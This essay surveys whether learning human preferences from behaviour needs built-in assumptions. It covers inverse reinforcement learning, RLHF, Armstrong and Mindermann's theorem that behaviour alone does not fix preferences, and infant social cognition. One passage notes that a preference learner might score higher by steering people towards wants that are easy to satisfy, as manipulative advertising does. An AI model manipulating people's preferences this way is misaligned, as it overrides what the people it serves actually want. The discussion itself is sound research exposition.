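# Whether learning human preferences from behavioural feedback requires innate assumptions about other agents

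## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Preference learning means trying to work out what someone wants from what they do. Infants have to do this because nobody gives them a description of what their parents want. So do computer programs when their designers want them to serve people but cannot fully specify what people want. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all studied this problem, often with little reference to one another, and they disagree about how much a learner must assume about other people before it can begin.

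A woman at a lunch counter has a salad and a slice of cake in front of her, and she takes the cake. A learner, which might be a child or a program, watches her and tries to work out what she wants.

A woman who chooses cake over salad presumably prefers cake. But she may have resolved to eat salad and given way, she may have misread the label on the salad, or she may be fetching lunch for a colleague. Her preference differs between these cases even though her behaviour is the same, if "preference" means what a person wants or would favour rather than what others see her choose. The learner has only behavioural feedback, which consists of her actions, her choices between options, and her approval, disapproval and corrections. Can the learner infer her preference from this feedback without starting assumptions about other minds? If not, where do those assumptions come from?

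### Reward function, policy and planner

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number. If the woman's reward function gives cake 2 and salad 1, she wants the cake more. The word "reward" can mislead because of its history. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that it came into the field from operant conditioning, the study of how animals learn from the consequences of what they do. Researchers now use reward functions both to represent what a person wants and to train a learner, but one function may not do both well.

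A policy is what an agent does in each situation, such as eating cake when she is tired and salad when she has lunch with her doctor. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a function p that turns a reward function R, which represents what she wants, into a policy p(R). The planner includes her biases and mistakes as well as her good sense. The learner observes at most p(R) and has to infer R without knowing p.

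To make progress, the learner needs a prior on the planner, which is an assumption about how people are likely to turn wants into actions. A prior is whatever a learner assumes before the data in question arrive, wherever the assumption came from. Suppose a careful chooser who wants salad takes the cake 5% of the time, and an impulsive one takes it 60% of the time. A learner that assumes 90% of people are careful expects someone who wants salad to take the cake about 10% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105). A learner that assumes only 50% are careful expects it about a third of the time. The first learner should therefore treat a choice of cake as fairly strong evidence that the person doesn't want salad, while the second should treat it as much weaker evidence. Without a prior on the planner, a learner can't calculate these probabilities, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that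 the person's policy is then compatible with any reward function.

### What the learner gets to see

Behavioural feedback comes in three main kinds. In a demonstration, the person acts and the learner watches, as at the counter. In a comparison, the person picks one of two options she is given. In approval and correction, the person responds to what the learner does. For example, if it brings her a salad, she might smile, frown, or swap the plate for one with cake.

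In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that a learner can treat all of these as choices. The learner needs to know which options the person chose from and how to translate each one into an outcome it can score. Knowing the options is easy for a comparison, because both are visible. For a demonstration, the options are everything she could have done, and the learner has to guess what those were. If she couldn't see the salad, taking the cake is weak evidence of how she ranks the two. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that gets the set of options wrong may infer the wrong reward.

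In this scheme, a "yes" means that what the learner did was at least as good as what the person expected it to do. To interpret the "yes", the learner therefore has to assume what she expected. A correction is a choice of one change over all the others she could have made.

The scheme is still in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits numerical ratings into it, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections together.

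### The noisily rational choice rule

None of this works without a link between how much she wants something and how often she picks it. The usual link is the assumption that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the options' value. For two options a and b,

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b))))

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. The parameter β measures how reliably the person's choices follow her wants. Let cake be ahead of salad by 1. At β = 0 she takes the cake half the time, which is to say that her wants make no difference. At β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time and at β = 3 about 95%. As β grows without limit she always takes the better option. Another name for the same assumption is Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics.

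The probability of each choice depends on β and the gap in reward only through their product. A woman who takes the cake 73% of the time may want it by a margin of 1 with a β of 1, or by a margin of 10 with a β of 0.1. We can't tell which from her choices between the two plates, however many we observe.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out one derivation of this curve. It starts from a person whose estimate of each option's value varies randomly from moment to moment, and who picks whichever option seems best at the time. If the variations are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the rule follows exactly, with β = 1. Smaller variations give a larger β. Jeon and colleagues derive the same rule differently. They assume only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed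 amount on average, and then use the probability distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions.

Either way, the rule is a fairly narrow prior on the planner. It allows only for random mistakes that get rarer as the stakes rise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that real departures from rationality are systematic, and cite loss aversion and framing effects. Suppose the woman wants to eat salad but gives in to cake every afternoon. More data then makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. If it starts out undecided between "she wants cake by 1" and "she wants salad by 1", and applies the rule with β = 1, then after one slice it is 73% confident that she wants cake, and after five it is over 99% confident.

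### Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible from a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The learner records what a person does in each situation, assumes some planner, and searches for a reward function that would make the record likely. It can then use that reward function to train its own policy. Imitation learning, which copies her behaviour directly, would be simpler, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes methods for it. But knowing what she likes might help in a restaurant that serves neither salad nor cake, where a copy of her habits at this counter would not help much.

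In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even so, they found the problem badly underdetermined, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since all policies then earn the same reward. They therefore favoured reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Later methods mostly replaced the assumption of perfect optimality with one of noisy rationality.

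Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the program to maximise it while collecting comparisons of new clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function to write down.

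For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a standard sequence. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to them. Last, they use reinforcement learning to push the model towards answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Many papers, Zeng and colleagues' among them, write β for the weight on that penalty. It has nothing to do with how rational anybody is.)

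The reward model is based on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength p_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert writes each strength as exp(r_i). Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_i) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), which is the noisily rational rule with β set to 1. The Elo system in chess is closely related and uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

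So RLHF has a planner too, though Lambert and colleagues observe that its literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues even adjusted their planner by hand before training began. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. Under this small theory of how human judges behave, a rater picks the better clip at most 95% of the time.

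A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Liu and colleagues note that under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify only differences in reward. For example, adding 10 to the value of both cake and salad changes no prediction. This limit doesn't affect the choice of lunch because the ranking stays the same, whereas uncertainty about the planner can reverse the ranking.

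### Three questions that get run together

The question of whether a learner needs innate assumptions about other agents combines three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

The learner needs a prior in the sense that it must favour some guesses over others to predict tomorrow's lunch from one slice of cake. This is true of any learner that generalises, so it establishes little about learning preferences in particular.

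The question is whether the prior must be specifically about other minds. A preference for simple explanations is also a prior, and it applies to tides as well as to people. The two kinds of prior can be hard to tell apart, as newborns' preference for faces shows. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* reviews the proposal that newborns have a dedicated face detector, named Conspec, and rival accounts in which general-purpose mechanisms produce the same preference. If the rival accounts are right, a general bias can direct an infant's attention towards people.

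The question is whether the prior must be innate, meaning present without having been learned or, in a machine, built in. Early appearance is poor evidence of innateness. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* reports that four-month-olds are sensitive to whether a feeding action makes sense, at least when a barrier is in view. But infants that age have already been fed many times and could have learned this sensitivity, and the paper leaves open whether it is innate or comes from early experience.

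The same mistake is easy to make about machines. Armstrong and Mindermann write that designers will have to build in "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions that link behaviour to preference and that observation alone cannot supply. Their argument bears directly on whether a prior is needed and what it must be about. It does not obviously settle whether a programmer has to write the assumption in or a system could get it from another source.

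### How much a learner might assume

Priors about people also differ in strength. Six candidates, roughly from weak to strong:

1. *Attend to faces and voices.* Newborns look preferentially at faces and eyes, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*, and prefer speech addressed to infants over speech addressed to adults, according to *Neural Responses to Multimodal Ostensive Signals in 5-Month-Old Infants*. A learner with only this assumption watches the woman and not the cutlery. It has no opinion yet about what she is up to.

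2. *Some things have goals.* The learner sorts the world into things that merely move and things that are after something. Her hand went to the cake because she was after the cake; the napkin that blew off the counter was after nothing.

3. *Agents pursue goals efficiently.* If she walks around a chair to reach the cake, the chair explains the detour. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* gives the standard example: by nine months, infants who see an animated ball jump a barrier to reach another ball treat reaching it as the goal, provided the barrier really was in the way.

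4. *Agents have beliefs.* She takes the salad while the cake stands hidden behind the coffee urn. A learner without the idea of belief concludes that she prefers salad. *Perceptual teleology* suggests how one assumption may lead to the other, since an action that looks inefficient, such as reaching straight for something with an obstacle in the way, can prompt the thought that the person has not seen the obstacle. The ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others is what psychologists call theory of mind.

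5. *Others are like me.* The learner asks what would make it take the cake, and credits her with the same reasons. *The practical other* classes this kind of understanding, simulation, as first-personal and dependent on introspection. It is a handy shortcut for a child among humans. For a program whose workings are nothing like hers it could be a bad one.

6. *Feedback is meant to tell me something.* She catches the learner's eye, points at the cake and names it. *Social cognition* describes eye contact of this sort as a signal that a deliberate and relevant message will follow. A learner that assumes so can ask why she picked this example to show, where another learner would log one more choice.

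The order is rough, since a learner could treat feedback as instruction without assuming that the instructor resembles it, and some would rank belief above likeness. But the list helps show what the choice rule assumes. Noisy rationality already assumes that people have goals and pursue them fairly efficiently. In its simple form, it doesn't account for a false belief about where the cake is, and it treats a deliberate lesson as a choice like any other.

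### Four views

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, so a learner needs assumptions about the planner or the reward function that go beyond what it observes.

A second view, from developmental psychology, is that humans are born prepared to engage with other minds. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* (Moll, Pueschel and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of this view in which newborns already take part in intersubjectivity, where two minds each respond to the other as a subject.

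The behaviourist account is that infants need no such concept, and that reinforcement and association explain social learning. The related but less strict "cognitive gadget" account in *The cultural evolution of teaching* is that infants have general prosocial tendencies but no inborn expectation of being taught.

On the remaining view, a learner needs assumptions about people but can acquire them. For instance, it could estimate a person's biases along with her preferences, or learn from many people before it has to interpret the person in the cake example.

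## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann start by giving the learner everything it could observe. This includes which situations can arise, what the woman at the lunch counter can do in each, and how likely each outcome is. It also includes her whole policy, so the learner can predict what she will do at any counter and would gain nothing from watching her longer. The learner only has to work out what she wants.

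They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with her policy π if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π. The learner must find the right compatible pair. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

So if she eats salad every day, the learner can infer that she loves salad, hates it or has no interest in food, provided it also assumes a suitable planner. The theorem also shows that any planner capable of producing her policy does so for at least one reward function. A learner that fixes the planner can therefore infer wants from behaviour, but the wants it infers depend on the planner it fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is do not imply conclusions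 about what ought to be.

### Seven salads in ten

A planner that ignores wants is a strange object, and you might hope that only strange objects cause trouble. But the ordinary choice rule has the same problem. Suppose the woman picks salad over cake at 7 lunches in 10, and the learner has watched so many lunches that it is sure of the rate. If she is noisily rational, then

0.7 = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(salad) − R(cake))))

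which rearranges to

β(R(salad) − R(cake)) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

As before, the data determine only the product. If β is positive, she prefers salad, by 0.85 when β = 1. If β = −1, she tends to pick what she likes less, so the same seven salad choices mean that she prefers cake by 0.85.

| What the learner assumes about her | β | Salad's lead over cake | Predicted salads in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses fairly well | 1 | 0.85 | 7 |
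| She chooses almost at random | 0.1 | 8.5 | 7 |
| She tends to pick what she likes less | −1 | −0.85 | 7 |
| She picks salad 7 times in 10 whatever she wants | none | any number | 7 |

Observing more lunches doesn't help, because all four assumptions predict the same behaviour. A learner that starts out 99% sure that β is 1 and not −1 will still be 99% sure after a million lunches, so its confidence that she likes salad comes entirely from its prior.

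In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares inferring preferences from behaviour with choosing between general relativity and a rival theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No data could distinguish the two theories, but a physicist needn't care, because both give the right predictions. The choice does matter for preferences, because someone may act on the preferences inferred. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps he would rather drink less but can't wake up without it, in which case an assistant should help him cut down. But a learner that is allowed to treat habits as mistakes could also decide that avoiding heroin is a mistake, since people who try heroin tend to want more.

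Regret measures how badly a learner does when it acts on a mistaken view of a person's preferences. It is the gap between the best result available and the result the learner gets, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

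The factor of one half comes from comparing a reward R with its negative, −R. For any strategy, the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst results available under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more. Suppose a customer at a lunch counter likes either salad or cake, and the lunch she likes is worth 1 and the other −1, so that the gap is 2. A helper that always serves salad has a regret of 0 if she likes salad and 2 if she likes cake. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

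### Why simplicity does not settle it

Results like these, called "no free lunch" theorems, are common in machine learning. They usually stop being an obstacle once the learner may prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, and scientists choose among them by preferring the smooth ones. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission saw little novelty in the regret bound, which Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and advised them to emphasise their claim that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem here.

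They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They describe three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person. In the first, the indifferent planner ignores its input and outputs π, and the reward is zero for everything, so the woman wants nothing, even when she eats lunch. In the second, a greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She therefore wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. In the third, an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the second pair's, so she always does what she most dislikes.

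Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair reproduces her policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are nearly that simple, because each is just the policy plus a few lines of code, such as a loop that searches the available actions for the highest number. A sensible account of her might be about as short, but it can't be much shorter.

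Every sensible account also has a mirror image that fits her behaviour equally well, in which she wants the opposite of everything. In the sensible account, (p, R), the planner p contains all her real biases and the reward function R contains all her real wants. A second planner, −p, reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would do. When −p is given −R, the two reversals cancel and it produces exactly her behaviour. The program for (−p, −R) is longer than the program for (p, R) by about two minus signs.

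Armstrong and Mindermann also consider changes to the simplicity criterion that might exclude the degenerate pairs. They argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't work, because the degenerate pairs take little longer to run than the policy does. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair already has one very simple part. A rule that the two parts must be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But someone could then use the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest, and divide the complexity between planner and reward function to satisfy the rule.

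### How much of this they prove

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first theorem and the regret bound. Their results about simplicity depend on the choice of programming language, because they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the woman is the one-character program "0" and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which turning a compatible pair into a degenerate pair or its mirror image takes at most c extra bits. They leave c to intuition and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

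The size of c limits how far simplicity can favour the sensible account over its mirror image. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the mirror image is ten bits longer, the learner starts out about a thousand to one against it, odds that most of us would accept. A proof that the two accounts differ by at most c bits allows for such a gap if c is ten or more. The reviewer had a similar concern about the degenerate pairs in the submitted version. The number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant, so the result means little unless the constant has an upper limit.

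The argument against simplicity depends on the claim that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They can't prove it because "sensible" here means "in line with human judgements about rationality", and they suspect that anyone who could define that formally would already have solved the problem.

The paper gives reasons for its assumption. People make systematic mistakes, and a full account of their behaviour has to include the size of each one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify how much stronger, and for whom. Judgements of rationality also vary. In a comparison Joan Miller published in 1984, Americans and Indians gave systematically different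 explanations of the same behaviour. People whom Slovic and Tversky asked about a famous puzzle over gambles disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition of someone's behaviour therefore includes information about the person who made it. The reviewer who had called the assumption unjustified found the paper's explanation of it convincing.

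The conjecture seems plausible for a complete account of a person, including her biases. It is less clear that it matters for simpler questions, such as whether she likes salad. To answer that, a learner may not need to know the exact size of her anchoring bias. A short assumption such as "people usually take what they like" may be enough, though the learner could not have deduced even that from her lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice.

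### The milder ambiguity that remains

Even if the learner knows the planner, some ambiguity remains, though it is much less alarming. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions a learner couldn't tell apart even with unlimited data. For a noisily rational person with a known β, they found two kinds of change to the reward function that leave her policy unchanged.

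Reward shaping is one way to change a person's rewards without changing her behaviour. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to the next situation s′. The discount factor γ is how much a reward at the next step is worth now. If holding a plate of cake has a Φ of 5 and every other situation has 0, she gains about 5 when she picks up the cake and loses 5 when she eats it. After discounting, the two cancel exactly. Her behaviour therefore can't reveal whether she enjoys picking up the cake or eating it, but a helper choosing her lunch doesn't need to know.

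The other change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the cake at this counter is as likely to be stale as fresh, and she can't tell which until she has it. Her choice depends only on the average value of taking cake. That average is 1 if fresh cake is worth 4 to her and stale cake −2, and it is still 1 if she has odd tastes and the two values are swapped. Either way she prefers the cake to a salad worth 0. But at a bakery where the cake is always fresh, she would choose the cake under the first reward function and the salad under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on outcomes in this way, there is no limit to how wrong a learned reward function can be wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

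But a learner can reduce this ambiguity by following her to the bakery, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. Observing her in more environments wouldn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their learner already knows what she would do in every situation.

Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Perfect choices show only which option is better, but when a rater's error rate depends on how much better it is, the choices also show the size of that gap. This is how choosing salad seven times in ten gave a gap of 0.85. The researchers warn that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so much of it comes from the assumption about the planner.

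Economists have a standard remedy for shaping, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out with a proof. They treat the reward of one action in each situation as known. In a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the known quantity is the cost of a new engine. Given these known rewards and the planner, behaviour determines the rest of the reward function. The known rewards are part of the model and do not come from the behaviour.

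There are also limits on predicting what an agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who has watched an AI system in one environment. They generously assume that the system is right about the effects of its actions there, that it always chooses what it believes is best, and that the observer can see the score it is trying to maximise.

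In one example, a medical program chooses between two treatments, A and B. It must then choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. Under the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the program has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

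For some changes to the environment, the observer can rule out some of the system's choices. It can rule out none if it can't specify what has changed, or if the system may be pursuing something other than the visible score and the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related. Assuming a partial link helps. On a scale where −1 means that the observer has learned nothing, the guaranteed minimum for one treatment's advantage is −0.4 if the score is the true goal, and −0.64 if a good score means success by the system's own standard at least 90% of the time. Bellot and colleagues thus reach Armstrong and Mindermann's problem from the other direction, because predicting what an agent will do in a new environment requires an assumption about what it wants.

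### Shared assumptions and the empathy module

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They conclude that humans must be using "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations".

Agreement shows that people share an assumption, but not that the assumption is correct. If everyone assumed that people want the opposite of what they choose, they would agree just as much. Agreement also doesn't show that the assumption is innate, since people might have acquired it.

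Armstrong has also tried to explain why so many people feel that the result must be wrong. They reason roughly that an observer can tell what Karl wants by watching him. Karl confirms the guess when asked, and the observer then uses it to predict correctly what he will do. They conclude that the observer has inferred preferences from behaviour, which is supposed to be impossible.

Armstrong accepts all of this except the last step. He proposes that humans have an empathy module, which uses someone's behaviour to estimate what they want, and a prediction module, which uses that estimate to predict what they will do. The modules differ little from person to person. Two observers agree about Karl because they use nearly the same empathy module, and Karl agrees with them because he applies it to himself, though he also knows his own thoughts. The predictions succeed because the two modules evolved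 together. If he is right, each check that seems to confirm the estimate relies on the assumption it is meant to test.

The modules are Armstrong's interpretation, and the theorems don't depend on them, but the modules do explain why an assumption could feel like an observation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he notes that people once applied the same machinery to the weather and came to believe in gods. "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of a storm than electromagnetism only to a creature that already has the machinery for understanding anger. A computer program for the Thor explanation would be much longer than one for electromagnetism.

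Programmers can also supply the assumption without noticing. Suppose they are building a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. They use their own sense of what readers want when they collect examples, and again when they adjust the program until its output looks sensible. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such a detector to do badly in unfamiliar situations, where the programmers' instincts are also less reliable.

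### Stances, charity and revealed preference

Philosophers and economists made assumptions of this kind long before anyone tried to program them. One example is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. As Armstrong quotes him, you treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The stance is useful because it predicts well. For example, you can predict a Go program's moves more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits.

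Armstrong objects that finding out what someone wants, to help her get it, is a different purpose from predicting what she will do. The learner in the theorems already predicts the woman perfectly. Every compatible pair predicts her equally well, so predictive success gives no reason to choose one pair over another.

The principle of charity comes closer to what the learner needs. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), advised anyone translating an unknown language to distrust a translation that has its speakers believing obvious absurdities. Donald Davidson gave the principle a larger role. An interpreter doesn't know what people believe or what their words mean, and can't work out either without the other. Davidson proposed assuming that people are mostly right about the world and working out the meanings from there. He thought interpreters couldn't begin without this assumption. A learner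 has a similar problem with the planner and the reward function, and has to make an assumption about one to work out the other.

David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) extended charity to desires. Roughly, an interpreter should credit a person with beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does, and that someone with his history ought to have. Charity about rationality alone would favour the greedy pair, in which the woman has never made a mistake. To conclude that she gave in to temptation, rather than simply wanting the cake, the learner needs some idea of what it would be reasonable for her to want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

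Paul Samuelson developed the corresponding idea in economics, revealed preference, in the 1930s and 1940s. It treats choices as rational and infers preferences from them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys modern versions, in which people also weigh the future consequences of their choices. To explain why the woman takes salad on some days and cake on others, economists add a "preference shock", a daily change in her tastes that she can feel but an observer can't see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices again follow the noisily rational rule.

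Machine-learning researchers and economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. A machine-learning researcher may treat the three days in ten when she chose cake as mistakes, while an economist would say she really did prefer cake on those days. Kang proves that choice data can't distinguish hidden shocks to her preferences from a built-in tendency to randomise. Yet a helper that treats the cake choices as mistakes will bring her salad every day, while one that attributes them to shocks will ask her first.

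Revealed preference can work well where people choose competently. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also describe a study that used Danes' choices about buying and trading cars to predict the effects of tax changes that Denmark had rarely tried. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the assumption that choices reveal preferences is often a good approximation, but they object that people can fail to reach a goal without wanting to fail.

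Assuming that people are rational is riskier when the learner can influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of manipulative advertising. If a woman buys a product after seeing such an advertisement, a learner that assumes she is rational concludes that she wanted it. But her purchase is also compatible with the advertisement having overridden what she wanted. A learner that is unsure which explanation is right may even score higher by its own measure if it pushes people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

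### Are people arbitrary functions?

A commenter called Veedrac objected that the theorems are about mathematical functions, whose signs anyone can reverse, whereas people are physical things. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann may have shown that simplicity can't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), but they haven't shown that it can't separate a person competently pursuing something good from a person incompetently pursuing something bad. Armstrong answered the objection at length.

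The discussion under the essay develops this with an analogy to temperature. We could number temperatures so that hotter things get lower numbers, and we couldn't choose between the two scales on grounds of simplicity, but some things would still be hotter than others. Likewise, the sign of a reward function might be arbitrary while the woman's liking for salad is a fact about her. The sensible account and its mirror image could then be two descriptions of the same brain.

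Armstrong replies that there is no such fact. Attributing preferences to someone means adopting a stance towards them, and humans adopt much the same stance because they share the same machinery. An outside observer without that machinery would have no reason to attribute any particular set of preferences to us. A superintelligent AI could predict us perfectly, conclude that we are fully rational, and not be wrong. Armstrong thinks it is enough that we have preferences as we interpret ourselves, and that the practical task is to get an AI to interpret us the same way. Veedrac asks whether Armstrong's argument would still hold for an observer that fully understood conscious experience.

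In his reply, Armstrong claims much more than his theorems prove. The theorems show that a policy doesn't determine preferences, but they leave open whether something else about a person does. Even if Veedrac's objection is right, preferences still can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because what suffering feels like isn't part of a policy. A learner could assume that people's decisions come from brains that evolved to pursue goals, which would make the mirror image look far-fetched, but that is a prior about people, and it has to be chosen carefully. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the idea that our biases were sensible in the environments where we evolved, and object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

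### Looking inside the head

If behaviour isn't enough, a learner could examine the brain as well. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility using a poker example. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money, and have called because she worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have called because she took his confidence as a sign that he had the cards. Alice would make the same call whether she wanted to win the hand or lose it.

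If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. To that extent the objection is correct, because an agent's internal workings can contain evidence about what it wants that a given piece of behaviour doesn't.

But this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents it. Someone has to decide which brain activity counts as wanting, which as expecting and which as habit, and that decision is another assumption linking observations to preferences. It may be a smaller assumption than one about the whole planner, and neuroscience might give us better grounds for it. Armstrong and Mindermann present the approach as one possible way forward. In Lewis's earlier version of the problem,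 the interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person, including those about the brain, and still needs charity to work out what the person believes and wants.

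## The case that humans are born prepared for other minds

Armstrong and Mindermann argued from theorems that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Many developmental psychologists already believed something similar, because infants respond to people in sophisticated ways before they have had much chance to learn how. These psychologists disagree about what is innate. Some think that newborns want company, and others think that infants know what an agent is. A desire for company and a concept of an agent would help someone learn other people's preferences in quite different ways.

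### The poverty of the stimulus

Much of the reasoning comes from linguistics. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by operant conditioning, in which people come to say what others have reinforced them for saying. Noam Chomsky's 1959 review objected that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a clear meaning for a rat in a laboratory box but hardly any in conversation. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or that it clashes with the wallpaper, and Skinner could name the stimulus only after hearing the remark. Chomsky also pointed out that children all learn much the same complicated grammar, quickly and without careful training. He concluded that humans are specially equipped to form hypotheses about language.

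Chomsky later called this kind of reasoning the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The usual example is how English speakers form questions. "The man is hungry" becomes "Is the man hungry?", so a child could conclude that you move either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause to the front. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is hungry". The first rule produces "Is the man who tall is hungry?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. If they have seldom heard a sentence that would separate the two rules, something other than the data must have favoured the right one. Some linguists, including Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, doubt that such sentences are so rare.

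The same argument applies to minds. Children come to agree about what people want, as they come to agree about grammar, even though the behaviour they have seen is compatible with many other conclusions. The argument is stronger for minds in one respect, because no observation of the woman's lunches could rule out the mirror image of her preferences. A single well-chosen question would expose the wrong rule about "is", so the argument about grammar depends on what children happen to hear.

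The last step, from "not learned from behaviour" to "innate", is weaker, because an infant also feels its own hunger and comfort and might reason from those to what other people feel. The poverty of the stimulus shows that the infant needs some assumption that doesn't come from observing behaviour, but psychologists have to study infants to find out where that assumption comes from.

### What might be innate

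Colwyn Trevarthen, a psychologist who filmed mothers playing with young infants in the 1970s, thought that infants are born with a motive to engage with another subject. He called the resulting exchanges primary intersubjectivity. In *Theories of the development of human communication*, Delafield-Butt and Trevarthen (2013) criticise theories of innate language programs for ignoring motives and feelings, so they disagree with Chomsky's followers as well as Skinner's. They think an infant can be emotionally aware of other people without a theory of mind, which they regard as a later and "optional" development.

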